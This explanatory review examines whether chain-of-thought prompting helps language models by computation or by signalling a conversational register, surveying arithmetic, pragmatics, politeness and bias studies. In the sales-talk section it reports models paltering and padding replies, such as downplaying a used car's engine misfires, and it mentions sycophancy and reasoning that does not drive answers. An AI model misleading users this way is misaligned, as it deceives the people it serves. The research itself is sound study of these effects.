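# Chain-of-Thought as Reasoning or as a Social-Register Signal: Explanations, Predictions and Tests

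## Step-by-step prompting, register and the question at issue

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write out intermediate steps (its chain of thought) before it answers. Researchers introduced the practice in 2022 to raise scores on arithmetic and logic problems, and much of the work on it still measures accuracy. But people also ask these models what someone meant by a remark, whether a poem is any good, or which of two cars to buy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning can change those answers too, and may make them longer, more literal, kinder or blunter. Nobody has settled why, and researchers disagree about how the answers usually change.

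### How a model writes an answer

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model as an estimate of the probability distribution over text. The model works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It takes in all the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The software around it picks one (in the simplest setting, always the most likely), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs.

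So the model's own words become part of its input. Suppose the question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. If the model answers immediately, it has to compute the total in one round. Once the text contains "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each is 6" and then "5 + 6 =", the next token is easy to predict, because an earlier round has done part of the calculation and later rounds can use the result.

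Tone can carry forward in the same way. A reply that opens with "What a lovely idea" is more likely to continue kindly than one that opens with "Assessment:", though neither opening contains a calculation. Earlier text can therefore affect an answer through the results it contains or through the kind of text it appears to be, and a chain of thought may affect it in both ways.

### From a prompting trick to a built-in mode

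The tennis-ball example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which used few-shot prompts. These show the model a few solved examples before the real question. In the ordinary prompt, the example about Roger gave only the answer, 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and it answered 27. When Wei and colleagues added the working to the example and changed nothing else, the model wrote out its own working for the apples, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the problem right.

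Eight worked examples of this sort more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models (from OpenAI and Google) on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. But the benefit was tiny or negative on problems that take a single step. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size) wrote fluent but illogical chains and gained nothing.

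Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out a chain of thought improved accuracy. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra rounds of processing but no content. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as prompting without reasoning. The style of the reasoning hardly mattered. Three people wrote worked examples in their own styles, one of them also wrote a terser version, and every set beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin. This is good evidence that the steps themselves help with arithmetic. It doesn't automatically apply to other kinds of questions, because a change of style that has no effect on a sum could still change a piece of advice.

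Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples, which made the prompt zero-shot, and added the phrase "Let's think step by step." They first placed the phrase at the start of the answer and let the model continue. Then they gave the model the question, the phrase and its own reasoning, followed by a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number that came next. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

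The phrase did not reliably improve answers to questions about everyday knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of ordinary facts about the world, it lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated facts, its effect depended on how Kojima and colleagues collected the answers. With a cue fitted to the question's format, the model scored 12.7% without the phrase and 54.8% with it. With a plain "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. Changing the cue had raised the baseline by more than forty points, with no written reasoning involved.

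Developers have since trained models to write out steps without being asked. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* identifies OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as the first of these reasoning models. In its thinking mode, such a model writes a chain of thought, feeds that text back to itself, and then answers. The text it writes on a particular occasion is its trace. Scientists still dispute what traces do. Quanta Magazine reports a 2024 result from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought, a result in tension with Wei and colleagues' finding that dots did not help. It also reports that researchers at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss on a formal reasoning task.

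Users of several flagship models can no longer switch thinking off. Anthropic's *Thinking* page lists Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among the models that return an error when a request tries to disable thinking. Readers of the output see at most a summary of the trace, written by a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort settings from low to max, without the "none" setting still available on GPT-6.1 Terra. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Pro does not support even the "minimal" level, and on models that do, "minimal" does not guarantee that thinking is off.

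A clean comparison between answers with and without reasoning is harder to get than it was in 2022, and switching reasoning off may not be enough. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), by Lei, Lin and colleagues, describes tests in which an ordinary step-by-step prompt could bring visible reasoning back while the switch stayed off. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), by Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, shows that many models reason in writing even when the prompt requests only the answer.

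### Register

A cookbook might have the line "Simmer for ten minutes, stirring occasionally." On the phone to a brother making the dish, its author would say something like "just let it bubble for ten minutes or so and give it a stir now and then." The instructions are the same, but they differ in register, the variety of language that suits a situation. A text can be factually correct and still be in the wrong register. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) uses the linguists Biber and Conrad's definition, in which register depends on the purpose of the communication, its audience, whether it is speech or writing, and the conditions under which people produce it.

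Language models pick up register from clues in the prompt, though imperfectly. Nieth and colleagues described situations to seven models and had them write conversations, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. They counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in each text and compared the pattern with human writing of the same kind. Every model differed from the human pattern in every setting, and the larger models were not consistently closer to it.

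People say "Let's think step by step" in some situations and not in others. A teacher might say it at a whiteboard, but it would sound odd said to a friend who has just handed over a slice of cake. Whether that difference affects a model's answers is an empirical question, and arithmetic scores were unlikely to reveal such an effect.

### "Some students passed", and the bad cake

Two small examples show how an answer can change when there is nothing to calculate.

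When a teacher says "some students passed," listeners conclude that not all of them did. In strict logic, the sentence would still be true if the whole class had passed. But someone who knew that everyone had passed would have said "all", so listeners treat the choice of "some" as informative. The philosopher Paul Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way, beyond the literal content, implicature. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, call "not all" the pragmatic reading and "some and possibly all" the literal one. The literal reading is appropriate in a logic exam, and the pragmatic one in a staff-room chat.

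In most contexts, "some" suggests "not all" and "or" suggests "not both". Other implicatures depend entirely on the situation. When a suspect is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and replies "I wore gloves", the reply means no, but the same words would not mean that elsewhere.

The second example is about politeness. A friend has baked a terrible cake and asks how it tasted. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) describes Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory that some things people say threaten the other person's "face", roughly their social standing, and that speakers have ways to reduce the threat. One way is to be indirect. Instead of "Turn the music down", a speaker can say "Could you turn the music down?" or just "The music is too loud."

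Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, use the cake to put numbers on this trade-off. They borrow a model that Yoon and colleagues built in 2020 to explain how people speak. The speaker has a private opinion of the cake, from one star to five, and picks a phrase from a short menu. Each phrase gets a score:

U_total = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

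The informational term, U_inf, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true star rating from the phrase. The social term, U_soc, is the expected value of the rating the listener infers, assuming that people are happier the better they think their cake was. The presentational term, U_pre, measures how well the phrase shows the listener the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to convey. The three weights, ω, differ from speaker to speaker. The speaker chooses a phrase with probability proportional to exp(α · U_total), where a larger α means that the speaker chooses the highest-scoring phrase more consistently.

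Calling a one-star cake "terrible" is informative but unkind, and calling it "amazing" is the reverse. People trying to be both informative and kind leaned towards phrases like "not amazing", which is true, leaves the baker some hope, and makes the speaker look considerate. The phrase also relies on implicature, because a decent four-star cake is "not amazing" either, so the baker has to work out why the speaker chose those words. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) points out that models of this kind mostly explain choices among a few fixed phrases, whereas people in open conversation have many more ways to be tactful.

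### Length, warmth and truth

Length, warmth and honesty need separate measurements, although "the answers got more sociable" can suggest that replies became longer, nicer and less honest together. Replies about the cake show how the three can vary independently. "It was terrible" is short, cold and true, while "Delicious!" is even shorter, warm and false. Three paragraphs on the sunken middle and the burnt base are long and true, but no warmer than "It was terrible".

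Length is the easiest feature to count and probably the easiest to misread. Ariel and colleagues used a judge model to examine long replies that other models gave to prompts asking for only the final answer. Between 44% and 68% of these replies, depending on the test, contained a step of reasoning. Most of the rest only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Text beyond what a question strictly requires is elaboration, which a reader may find useful or tiresome.

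*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several ways a reply can fail its reader. Sycophancy is insincere flattery and agreement. Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance, like an advertisement for a red car with "style, charm, and adventure". Paltering is using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. A paltering reply can be brief and businesslike, and every sentence in it can be accurate. A move towards answers that please, reassure or agree with the listener, called a sociable shift here, may therefore involve falsehood or may not. Added length does not prove that such a shift has occurred.

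### What caused the change?

Suppose a model is asked about the one-star cake and picks "not amazing". Someone then adds "Let's think step by step", and the model picks "terrible" or "good" instead. What caused the change?

In the tennis ball problem, an obvious possible explanation is that the model wrote down the 6 and then used it. The cake example has no such intermediate result. The model already has the star rating, and the rest is a matter of what to say to a friend. Adding the phrase changes two things at once, since it puts an instruction with its own overtones into the prompt and leads the model to write text before answering. Either could be responsible. The written steps might help the model weigh the situation, or the phrase might mark the exchange as a lesson instead of a chat, and other explanations are possible. Thinking mode is a further complication because the model produces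 a trace without the instruction.

Studies also disagree about the direction of the change. Liang and colleagues found that instructing models to reason first consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering, which looks like a shift towards padding and salesmanship. Murthy and colleagues found that reasoning versions of commercial models gave more weight to information than to the listener's feelings. In tests by Kou and colleagues, thinking made 30 of 40 openly available models more literal about "some" or "or", and four less literal. Replies such as "I wore gloves", which only context can explain, tended to become easier for the models to interpret. In *SI-Bench* (2025), a test built on conversations between people, judges who did not know which reply was which preferred direct replies to those written after a chain of thought, for every model compared.

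Some of this disagreement may be only apparent. Liang and colleagues added an instruction, Kou and colleagues mostly turned a thinking setting up or down in an otherwise unchanged model, and Murthy and colleagues partly compared different models from the same company. They also scored different things, and a longer reply could contain both more empty phrases and more information.

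## Five explanations and what each predicts

At least five explanations could account for the change in a model's verdict on the cake. The written steps may help the model work out its answer (the reasoning explanation). The instruction, or the tone of the steps, may signal what kind of conversation the model is in (the register explanation). Writing reasons may lead the model to favour answers that are easy to defend (the justification explanation). Reasoning may make the model pursue whatever goal the prompt already set more strongly (the amplification explanation). Or social forms of language, such as arguing with oneself, may be part of how models reason (the conversational-reasoning explanation). Several could be true of the same model at once.

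### Steps that do work

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. A longer question gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers, so one run of the model can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. To use the result of one run at the start of the next, the model has to write it out as text.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formalized this intuition in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is how many operations must happen one after another. A transformer that has a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, and that answers immediately, can solve only problems that can be solved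 by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows. For any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, some transformer can solve it by writing T tokens first, because each token can record one gate's output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers with no limit on the length of the chain can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

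Those theorems describe what a suitably built transformer could do. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on every transformer, however it was trained. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any constant-depth circuit can reach. If an experimenter replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler or a restatement of the question, the transformer's accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling.

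In one test by He and colleagues, a model gets a list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and has to name the final orientation. Order matters, so counting the rotations of each type doesn't help, but a chain that records the orientation after every rotation solves the problem. Small transformers trained to write such chains were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When they replaced the chains, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as blind guessing (1.7%). Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model, solved 62% of four-rotation problems with its chain. Without a chain, no model they tried exceeded 3%.

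This also helps explain the conflicting results on rows of dots, which did not help Wei and colleagues' models but worked in place of readable reasoning in the New York University experiment. Dots give the model more room for parallel work within a run, He and colleagues point out, but they carry no result forward, so they can help only on tasks that the model can split into parallel parts.

For long calculations, the reasoning explanation is about as secure as anything in this field, but it isn't obvious that choosing a phrase for a friend takes many steps in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on how many basic operations Google's Gemma 3 models could perform in sequence before writing a token. The bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. A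 model may use far fewer, but these bounds leave plenty of room for it to choose a tactful phrase without writing out its reasoning first.

Accuracy scores show a similar divide. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning added 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, and 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests that mostly test knowledge. Kurtulush warns that the models may have seen some of those questions in training, which would make answering directly look easier than it is.

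A different version of the reasoning explanation suits everyday questions better. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, start from the fact that documents tend to stick to a topic. Suppose someone asks about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can join two things it knows well. If A is the country, B the capital and C the climate, the model replaces a poor direct estimate of P(C|A) with

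P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) · P(B|A),

which holds when A tells you nothing more about C once you know B.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through intermediate variables helps in a simple case, a chain of variables in which the learner only sees neighbours together. For two variables that never appear together, the learner's best direct estimate gives each of the k possible values a probability of 1/k. If the true probability is p, the squared bias of this estimate is (p − 1/k)². Going through the intermediate variables multiplies the squared bias by (1 − λ)², where λ lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate is always closer to p on average.

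They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables. Writing intermediate variables helped when the training data came in local clusters that matched the real links. It gave no substantial advantage when the training data showed nearly all the variables together, or when the intermediate variables were irrelevant. In the cake example, a model may have learned what one star means and how people feel about their own baking, but from training data that seldom combined the two. Writing both down might then lead to a better phrase. This is a plausible explanation of tact, but the experiment only used variables with the values 0 and 1.

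### A cue to the kind of conversation

Models learn from text in which "Let's think step by step" presumably comes before worked solutions more often than before casual conversation. A model that produces likely continuations should therefore reproduce the style of a worked solution along with its steps. It may spell out what a friend would leave unsaid or define a word that needs no definition.

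Li and colleagues mention two older findings that make this believable. The bare instruction raises scores even though it contains no information about the problem, and worked examples with incorrect steps can also help. Li and colleagues conclude that the form of a chain of thought matters at least as much as its content, and they attribute the form's value to extra computation. A supporter of the register explanation could use the same findings to argue that the form cues the model to write a particular kind of text.

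The social-register explanation has two versions, which need different tests. In the first, the instruction is the signal, so it should change the answer even if the model writes no trace before answering. In the second, the signal is the tone of the trace, which carries over into the answer, and the instruction matters only because it produced that tone. The second version can also apply to thinking mode.

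Some evidence for an instruction signal comes from a model's internal activity. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern in Llama 3.1 8B that became stronger with "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think", in some cases stronger than with the usual step-by-step prompt. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the pattern looks more like a marker of reasoning mode than a measure of reasoning quality. Asking for a step-by-step restatement of the problem, which has the format without the reasoning, activated the pattern less than asking for a direct answer did. So the model has such a signal, but it doesn't simply track numbered-list formatting, and these results don't connect it with tact.

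The setting of a task can greatly affect how well a model does. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) compares the same tasks posed plainly and inside a conversation. On one task, Mistral Small 24B scored 0.88 on the plain version and 0.30 in the dialogue. With only the description of its role in the dialogue added, it still scored 0.85. If a few words about the situation were enough to shift a model into another register, and that register lowered the score, the role description should have had a larger effect. The dialogue also added more than a change of register, including earlier turns to keep track of.

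The register explanation doesn't require the new register to be friendly. "Step by step" may evoke a textbook or an exam, which call for literal, complete and rather impersonal answers. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes a similar effect in a task where models estimated how a particular group of people would judge the toxicity of a text. Models that reasoned tended to drift from estimating the group's judgements towards applying a rubric, as an examiner would. This could make the estimates worse, in a direction that depended on the model's existing bias. The register explanation could therefore account for either a more literal answer to "some students passed" or a more soothing answer about the cake. This flexibility is a weakness unless someone establishes in advance which register the phrase evokes.

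### Emotion, morality and prior expectations

In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on questions without a single correct answer. They asked six models to label the emotions in some online comments and the moral values in others. The prompt contained up to 15 examples, each with labels and an expert's written reasoning. For comparison, they mismatched the comments, reasoning and labels so that the model could not learn how they were related.

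Scrambling the examples made little difference to the larger models. Their answers after proper examples were closer to their answers after scrambled ones than to the human labels. The experts judged 95% of GPT-4o's chains of thought about emotion to be reasonable after proper examples, and 89% after scrambled ones. Chochlakis and colleagues concluded that the chain-of-thought format triggers "reasoning priors", ready-made ways of reasoning about a topic, which the evidence in the prompt barely changes.

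This fits the register explanation well, since the format seems to prompt a manner of reasoning regardless of what the examples contain. But the test concerned labels, so it provides no evidence about whether answers became kinder. It was also small, with 100 comments for each of the two tasks, and used models that are now old.

The human labels were also a problem. They merged the opinions of several people, who often disagreed, so the model might have received inconsistent labels. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024), by the same group, tested this by using each person's labels separately. Merging distorted the results, but it didn't account for the whole gap between these models and smaller ones trained directly on the labels.

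Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what proportion of people would call a comment hateful or see a particular emotion in it. They tested ordinary chat models with and without a step-by-step prompt, and compared them with related models trained to reason through rewards for verifiably correct answers. On the comments that divided people most, the prompt brought ordinary models closer to the human split in 70% of comparisons, but the models trained to reason did better than the ordinary models in only 18%.

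Chain of thought therefore doesn't always prevent a model from revising its first impression. Training on problems with one correct answer may encourage a model to look for one when none exists. The 2024 finding holds for few-shot prompts and the models of that time, and it would be a mistake to extend it to written reasoning in general.

### Reasons that defend an answer

*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) draws on the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people mostly reach conclusions by fast intuition and then look for arguments to support them. This works well in a group, where others can attack the arguments, but someone reasoning alone may just grow more confident. Models learned from what people wrote, so their chains of thought could work the same way. If they do, then when no answer is provably right, a model would settle on the one that is easiest to support with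 good-sounding reasons.

Several experiments fit the first half of this account, in which the conclusion comes before the reasons. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured the probability of each answer when the model replied directly, and treated this as the model's prior belief. This belief skewed both the reasoning the model wrote and how it used that reasoning to answer.

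A hint in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), 58% of responses to prompts without a hint contained at least one step that influenced the answer. When the prompt hinted at a particular answer, the figure was 15%, although the chains had roughly as many steps. Much of the reasoning apparently no longer affected the answer. *CLASH* (2025), a test of high-stakes dilemmas about values, found that unsuccessful chains often committed to a wrong judgement early or too strongly.

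In *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3.1 8B favoured answer C on multiple-choice questions. After "Let's think step by step", it chose C almost exclusively and never chose D. The probability the model assigned to each letter before seeing a real question accounted for 68% of the variation in its choices without reasoning and 93% with it. When Moore and colleagues made the model evaluate every option separately, that share fell to 35% and accuracy improved. Oddly, the model favoured the letters to which it had assigned *lower* probabilities, and Moore and colleagues have no explanation for this.

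The other half of the account, that reasons move a model towards the most defensible answer, has less support. These experiments mostly show models keeping an answer they already favoured, whereas in the cake puzzle the answer changed. Both answers are easy to defend, "terrible" because of the single star and "good" if kindness counts as a reason. To make a real prediction, an experimenter would have to find out which answer people consider easier to defend before seeing the model's answer.

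### A stronger push towards the same goal

The amplification explanation could account for studies that found opposite shifts. If reasoning strengthens whatever goal the prompt has set, it should lead to more comfort when the prompt is about comforting a friend and to more literal readings when the prompt is about a logic test.

In the formula for polite speech used by Murthy and colleagues, amplification in its simplest form is a rise in α, the consistency of the speaker's choices, while a change of register would alter ω, the weights that represent the speaker's values. Suppose two phrases score 1.0 and 0.5. With the weights unchanged, raising α from 1 to 4 increases the speaker's chance of picking the better phrase from 62% to 88%.

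*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers a rough parallel, fitting a similar formula to models' choices between options with uncertain payoffs. Models were generally more consistent when they explained their choice first, while the effect on their risk aversion was mixed, which is roughly what amplification implies. A bias towards options in a particular position also grew in three of the four models, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 3 8B, however, the bias reversed, from 0.31 to −1.14, which amplification can't explain because it would only strengthen an existing preference.

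*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a biased message from a user made a model's judgement more biased. Most of the models somewhat resisted the content of the message, but DeepSeek-V3 amplified it, which the study connects with that model's training on chains of thought. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained differently, also amplified it, so other differences between the models may be responsible.

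If reasoning has an amplifying effect, longer reasoning should have a larger one. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) counted the reasoning tokens that seven models used on tests of six classic human biases. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce or increase the biases, although where scores moved, they moved further from the human pattern. These results count against the idea that deliberation cures bias, and they give only weak support to amplification.

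### Debate inside the trace

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that social language is part of the real reasoning, whereas the explanations so far treat it as separate. They collected traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems and compared them with the output of ordinary chat models. They used a judge model to check for signs of conversation, such as questions that the trace goes on to answer, changes of viewpoint and open disagreement.

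Questions followed by answers appeared more often in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in the text of DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning relative, by about 35 percentage points after allowing for length. When rewriting a sentence, R1 generated objections to its own suggestions ("Wait, that's not a word"), while V3 mostly generated suggestions without revisiting them. Such exchanges were more common on hard problems.

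The best argument for this explanation is that conversational behaviour appeared in small models that Kim and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting. Models first trained on dialogues then improved faster than models first trained on monologues, particularly early in training. Strengthening an internal feature linked to conversational surprise also raised accuracy on a number puzzle.

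These debates are social in form but not especially nice. The reasoning models both disagreed and agreed more than the chat models did. For the argument to explain a sociable shift, the conversational manner would have to carry over from the trace to the answer, but a debate could also end in a blunter verdict on the cake. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured accuracy rather than warmth.

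### Thinking aloud and explaining to someone

Psychologists faced a related problem when they asked people to report their thoughts during a task. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who simply voice the thoughts they are already having think much as they would in silence, though a little more slowly. Explaining those thoughts to someone is different, because it requires connections the speaker wouldn't otherwise have made. When Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled the available experiments in 2011, they found that thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance, while explaining tended to improve it.

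When people talk to an AI assistant, reasoning and social signaling may be hard to tell apart. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who later succeeded without help had voiced their own thinking to the assistant more often than those who struggled. The comparison was exploratory, and the people who succeeded may have voiced more of their thinking just because they had more worth saying.

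"Let's think step by step" could be a request for private working or for a lesson, and in people those have different effects. The parallel between people and models is limited, because a person who thinks aloud has the thought anyway, whereas a model that writes down an intermediate result gains a computation it might not otherwise have had.

### Predictions

The table lists each explanation's predictions for five tests. "Shift" means the difference, in any direction, between a model's answers with and without the step-by-step prompt. The predictions apply to questions like the one about the cake, and each assumes that no other explanation applies.

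In the first test, the model sees the step-by-step prompt but is not allowed to write a trace. Asking for a brief reply is not enough, so the experimenter has to force the answer by starting it and cutting it short. Ariel and colleagues tested 36 models, and the most accurate one seemed to gain only 2.7 points from chain of thought when they compared it with brief answers they had asked for but not forced. The gain was 16 points when they compared it with forced answers.

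In the second test, a model receives the trace but not the step-by-step prompt. The third keeps every step and changes only the manner of the writing. The fourth keeps only the beginning of the trace. Maths results from He and colleagues show what the reasoning explanation predicts for this test. Qwen3-32B solved 13% of the problems from a competition with a quarter of its chain and 60% with three quarters. Both figures closely followed how often the kept part already contained the answer. The last test adds an instruction to be accurate rather than pleasing.

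Explanations with the same letter in a column make the same prediction, so the predicted result alone could not tell them apart.

| Explanation | No trace | Trace transplanted | Tone rewritten | Trace cut short | Accuracy instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Shift disappears (a) | Shift follows the trace (b) | No effect (c) | Shift appears only once the useful result is on the page (e) | Shift remains, because the steps already served accuracy (g) |
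| Register: the instruction is the signal | Shift remains | Shift stays behind with the instruction | No effect (c) | Full shift, wherever the cut falls | Shift shrinks if the new instruction signals a different kind of conversation |
| Register: the tone of the trace is the signal | Shift disappears (a) | Shift follows the trace (b) | Shift changes with the tone (d), even though the steps are the same | Shift appears early, with the first sentences (f) | Shift shrinks only if the trace changes its tone |
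| Justification | Shift disappears (a) | Shift follows the trace (b), less so if the receiving model leaned the other way | No effect while the reasons stay the same (c) | Shift appears early, once the trace takes a side (f) | Answer moves to whatever is easiest to defend as accurate |
| Amplification | Shift disappears (a) | Shift follows the trace only if the new prompt sets the same goal | No effect (c) | Shift grows steadily with the length kept | Answers move towards accuracy, and further with reasoning than without |
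| Conversational reasoning | Shift disappears (a) | Shift follows the trace (b) | Shift changes with the tone (d), and accuracy falls if the debate goes | Shift appears only once the debate is settled (e) | Shift remains, because the debate already served accuracy (g) |

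## How answers change: padding, tact and stated values

Step-by-step reasoning changes final answers to questions that need no calculation. Researchers have found that it adds padding to sales talk, makes replies to awkward messages clumsier, slightly changes answers to surveys about values and, in some experiments, greatly reduces generosity in games with money. No single description, such as "friendlier" or "colder", fits all of these changes.

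### Padding in sales talk

Liang and colleagues tested models in roles that encourage puffery. Their test has 100 assistants, most of them with something to sell or recommend. Each assistant appears in four versions, in which its background information mentions a strength of the product, mentions a weakness, leaves out the important feature, or is missing. Each version comes with six questions, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. Some questions ask for an overview or a recommendation, and others invite agreement ("I'm assuming the risks aren't really a concern, right?"). One assistant has to sell a used red car with engine misfires. In that role, GPT-4o-mini called the car "definitely eye-catching" and wrote that the misfires "may be an easy fix for someone handy with cars".

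In the chain-of-thought condition, models were prompted to reason inside a marked block before replying. A judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, checked each reply for four faults: empty rhetoric, paltering (misleading with true statements), weasel words such as "many experts say", and claims without evidence. Empty rhetoric and paltering rose consistently across models, by 20.9 and 11.5 percentage points respectively in GPT-4o-mini.

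Longer replies might explain some of this. The results give the share of replies that contain a fault, and a longer reply has more chances to contain one. If every sentence had a 5% chance of containing empty rhetoric, 40% of ten-sentence replies would contain some, compared with 54% of fifteen-sentence replies. But length alone should have increased all four faults. Weasel words became rarer in most models, though not in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unverified claims rose by 16.4 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Length therefore cannot explain the whole change. Scoring replies of equal length would show how much it does explain. These four models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

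Identifying these faults is partly a matter of taste. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label replies, the raters hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. The judge model matched the majority on 70% to 90% of replies, and on all of those where at least 80% of the raters agreed, so its verdicts are most reliable in clear cases.

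Another prompt in the study, which bears on the amplification explanation, told the model to serve a company's interests as well as the user's. This strengthened the sales motive directly, and all four faults, including weasel words, became more common. If reasoning merely amplified that motive, it should have made weasel words more common too. A defender of amplification could reply that a keener salesman would hedge less, because "this car is reliable" sells better than "this car may be reliable", but the company prompt didn't reduce hedging.

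Liang and colleagues also measured how closely a model's claims followed its beliefs. They correlated the probability the model gave a statement in a multiple-choice question with whether it asserted that statement to the user. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of this correlation, so a score of 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated. Reasoning moved the index from 0.952 to 0.955 in GPT-4o-mini and from 0.987 to 0.958 in GPT-4o, and neither change was statistically significant. Both scores started so close to 1 that they could hardly have risen.

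GPT-4o-mini's increase in paltering is probably more worrying than its increase in empty rhetoric, even though it was smaller. In a separate shopping experiment in the same study, paltering was associated with markedly worse purchases, while empty rhetoric made no significant difference.

Models may also pad answers because they are unsure, which has little to do with charm. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, define a verbose answer as one that would mean the same if it were shorter. They gave 14 models questions with answers of at most three tokens and told them to be as concise as possible. GPT-4 still gave verbose answers about half the time. Verbose answers were less accurate than concise ones, by 27.6 points on a set of questions about research papers, and the models were less certain of them. The experiment didn't compare answers with and without a chain of thought.

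### "Do you have iced tea?"

*Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023), from the early days of chain-of-thought prompting, measured elaboration without asking a judge what counts as empty. It described situations such as a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, where a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A bare "no" would answer the question, but people usually add something useful, most often the iced coffee, and rarely mention the wine. GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, tended to list every drink available.

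In a second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues paired each list of options with two stories, so that the most useful option depended on why the customer was asking. A customer who wants to cool down might need a different suggestion from one who wants caffeine. The researchers gave GPT-3 each situation either alone or after one example from another situation. The example contained an explanation of which option was most relevant and why, a sample answer that offered this option, or both. The table shows the share of replies that offered only the most useful option and the share that listed every option. Most of the remaining replies offered other options or combinations.

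| Who answered | Only the most useful option | Every option |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-3 with no example | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-3 with an explanation only | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-3 with a sample answer only | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-3 with an explanation and a sample answer | 45% | 9% |

GPT-3 copied the form of an answer more readily than the reasoning behind it. The explanation made GPT-3 much more likely to offer just the best option, but it barely reduced the recitals of the menu. A single sample answer eliminated them, and adding the explanation to that answer brought some of them back.

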